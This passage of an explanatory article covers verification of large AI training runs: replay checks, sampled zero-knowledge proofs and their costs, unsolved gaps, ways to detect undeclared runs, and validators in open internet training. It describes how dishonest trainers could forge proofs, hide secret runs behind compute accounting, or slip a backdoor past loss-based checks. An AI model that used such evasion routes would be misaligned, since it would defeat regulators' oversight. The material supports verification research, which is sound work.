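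Replaying 44 random steps gives the verifier a 99% chance of catching a trainer who faked 10% of the run's steps. At up to $1,000 per step, this would cost at most $44,000. But the verifier also needs the training state just before each chosen step. If the trainer saved only every 100th state, the verifier would have to rerun an average of about 50 steps to recover each one. That adds up to about 2,200 steps, which would cost up to $2.2 million.

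To catch a trainer who faked 0.1% of the steps, the verifier needs about 4,600 checks, costing up to $4.6 million. The checks would fall in nearly every interval between checkpoints, so the trainer would have to repeat more than three quarters of the run to supply the states it hadn't saved. Saving the state more often would reduce this work but take more storage. Storing one full state per 100 steps already costs about $3 million a year at the rate Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow, which is $50,000 a year for 81 TB.

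The verifier can use a smaller cluster and wait longer. With 1,024 H100s, a step would take about 16 minutes. To reproduce the step exactly, however, the smaller cluster has to add up the gradients in the same order as the original 16,384 GPUs. Open-1B's software ensures this, but its 5.2-fold slowdown would raise the cost of the 405-billion-weight run from $100 million to $520 million.

### How would a sampled proof work?

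Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove individual operations without giving the auditor the weights or data. Their design has five parts:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of one training step. The auditor then picks some examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves that it ran one step on them correctly.
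2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes in a chain.
3. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines. This can be a passive tap that the auditor installs, or a network card in the trainer's cluster that signs its own reports.
4. The trainer keeps the weights from the latest 100 steps. For older steps, it has to keep everything or recreate them exactly from earlier checkpoints.
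5. The auditor challenges the trainer on randomly chosen values. The trainer repeats that part of the step on its GPUs and proves that the values match the earlier hashes and that the calculation between them is correct.

The network device is necessary because all the other hashes come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. With the device, the invented hashes would also have to match the traffic it observed.

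The trainer makes the proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a succinct proof that it ran correctly. The machine checks a sample of the values from the GPUs instead of repeating the training. It uses ready-made equations for floating-point arithmetic, which split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. VeriLoRA's proofs, by contrast, cover a fixed-point version of the model.

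Because of rounding, the auditor can't use the usual sum-check and samples entries instead. One of Llama's matrix products, for example, has about 33.6 million entries. Each is a sum of 16,384 products and takes about 1.5 million equations to check. If the auditor samples 4,605 entries, the chance of missing every false entry is about 10⁻²⁰ when 1% of the entries are false, but about 95% when only 336 are.

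### Where do the low cost estimates come from?

The plan would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million. Most of this comes from deterministic kernels, the only part that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured in full training steps. When they trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, these kernels slowed training by 1.6% on texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% on 4,096 and 8.2% on 8,192. Training on longer texts could therefore cost more than the estimate. Hashing the intermediate values would add another 0.5% to 1.5%.

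The proofs themselves would cost only about $326,000. That would pay for 10,000 checks of a single operation, 600 checks of one or more layers, and 10 checks of a full step. Each full-step proof would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000.

Even a full-step proof would cover very little of the training. The estimate assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, but the run's total operations imply about 156 million tokens per step. An H100 can train on 2,048 tokens in about 12 seconds, so the proof would take roughly two million times as much GPU time as the training it covers. The auditor could choose at random among the thousands of small batches in a step, but would probably miss a false one.

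Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) put the overhead of existing zero-knowledge methods at about 500,000 times the cost of training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. They describe their own overhead as about five orders of magnitude lower, but the higher figure appears to be for proving all of the training, while the lower one is mainly the cost of preparing for spot checks. Almost all of the saving comes from leaving most of the run unproved.

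Faster proof systems could narrow this gap. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves a 31-billion-weight model's answers at 53 tokens per second on one H100. The earlier zkLLM reached about 2.6 tokens per second on a 13-billion-weight model. Neither system proves training, which also involves gradients and updates. Proving also works best on dedicated machines. Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users were active on the same hardware.

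Some claims need far fewer proofs. If the developer promises to stay below a compute limit, the auditor can compare the number of steps in the trainer's record with the number the network device observed, and check whether random batches came from the committed dataset. If the trainer secretly used 10% more data, checking 49 batches would catch it 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Ruling out a small forbidden dataset takes many more checks. If the trainer used 0.1% more data, the auditor would need to check about 4,600 batches for the same 99% chance of catching it.

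### What the plan does not cover yet

Developers of large models usually split each layer's matrices among the GPUs in a machine, a method called tensor parallelism. The GPUs must then add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that, for large transfers, adding the results in a fixed order reduced the speed of the connection by 64% to 89%. They estimate that even the better setting could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, which the 2% to 10% estimate doesn't include. They propose writing a faster program for fixed-order addition.

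The network device can't monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine, so the auditor would have only the trainer's own hashes for calculations that use that traffic. Baker and colleagues think the links between individual chips would be very hard to tap because they are proprietary and carry around a terabyte per second.

The plan also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few parts of the network. Those parts are selected as the model runs, so the trainer would have to commit to the selections and prove them too. The omission is serious because several leading models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use this design. For reinforcement learning, a proof would also have to cover how the model generated and scored each answer. Training across several data centres needs a further extension, since different organizations may control the links between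 them.

Hardware faults also complicate exact checking. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a run of this size to have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong result without warning. If the auditor excused such errors, a dishonest trainer could pass off deliberate changes as faults.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. The biggest technical risk is in proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of this step in native floating-point arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

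### How could a regulator find undeclared runs?

A developer could give a perfect proof of a permitted run on one set of chips while training a forbidden model on another, or use the same chips for both at different times.

Shavit designed a system of inspections around this problem in 2023. The software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, and developers would keep a training log for every run. An inspector who found a snapshot would ask for the matching log, and the developer would have to prove that the logged training produced those weights. Regulators would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. Shavit based the proof on proof-of-learning because cryptographic methods were too slow for long runs of large models.

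Baker and colleagues say a regulator has to confirm that declared runs happened as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A proof of training settles the first question and can help with the second.

One proposal for known data centres is compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips did, for example from their power use, and checks whether the declared work explains nearly all of it. The estimate is difficult because AI chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the task. A developer could also add useless operations to a declared program without running them, or declare the same job twice, to cover for the time spent on a secret run.

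If a company owns enough GPUs, a large training run could fit within a small percentage error in accounting for their use. A company with 100,000 H100s has 876 million GPU-hours a year, and the 405-billion-weight run would take about 26 million of them, or about 3%.

Baker and colleagues add that accurate accounting would also limit how much computing a developer could spend on forging a proof.

Hidden data centres are a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Spreading training over several sites makes this harder. Sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. One alternative is to restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips.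 Each group could still run finished models but would exchange gradients with other groups too slowly to take part in a large training run.

Much of this technology needs years of development, but Baker and colleagues say that states could introduce whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, so keeping a similar run secret would depend on many people staying silent. However, developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

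### Can replay work over the open internet?

Replay is easier on a developer's own cluster, where the chips are usually alike, the connections are fast, and the developer holds the complete training state. Networks that train over the internet often lack all three.

Long compares internet connections of about 100 megabytes per second with cluster connections of 200 gigabytes per second. Sending one full training state of the 405-billion-weight model would take about 24 seconds in the cluster and 13.5 hours over the internet. Participants must send any proofs along with their updates, so Long argues that a proof must be much smaller than the gradient, as well as take little compute to make.

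*Covenant-72B* reduced its traffic by having each peer train alone for 30 steps on at least eight B200 GPUs. The peer then sent a compressed summary of its weight changes, which works out to about 2 GB. Anyone with these summaries can repeat the calculation that combines them into the shared model. But to repeat a peer's 30 steps, a verifier would also need the peer's AdamW state, which stays on the peer's machine. At four bytes per number, the state is about 580 GB and would take 1.6 hours to upload. The verifier would then need similar GPUs for about as long as the peer used them.

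Other networks have more varied hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes an open run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Exact replay across such a mix would need special software that could slow everyone down. Allowing for rounding differences instead would bring back the tolerance that forgers exploit. Agora also divides the model among the participants so that none ever holds all the weights. A verifier could check one participant's part from its inputs and outputs, but replaying the whole model would require someone to collect the weights that the design keeps apart.

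Participants may also join, leave or fall behind during a run. If the network applies updates as they arrive, the weights depend on which updates arrived and in what order. A verifier can't repeat the run without a record of both, and a participant that has left may be unable to supply its part of the training state.

The large open runs have used simpler checks on workers. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone join and used a validator to score the updates. The validator measured the model's loss on small batches before and after applying a peer's update. It tested only some of the peers each time and kept a running ranking. It also gave a negative score if an update improved the loss less on the peer's assigned data than on other data, which helps to catch copied updates. The system then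 scaled each update relative to the median size so that no single peer could dominate. These tests reward updates that improve the model, however a peer produced them, so they don't prove that the peer ran its 30 steps or used only its assigned data. A backdoor that barely affects the loss on ordinary text could also pass.
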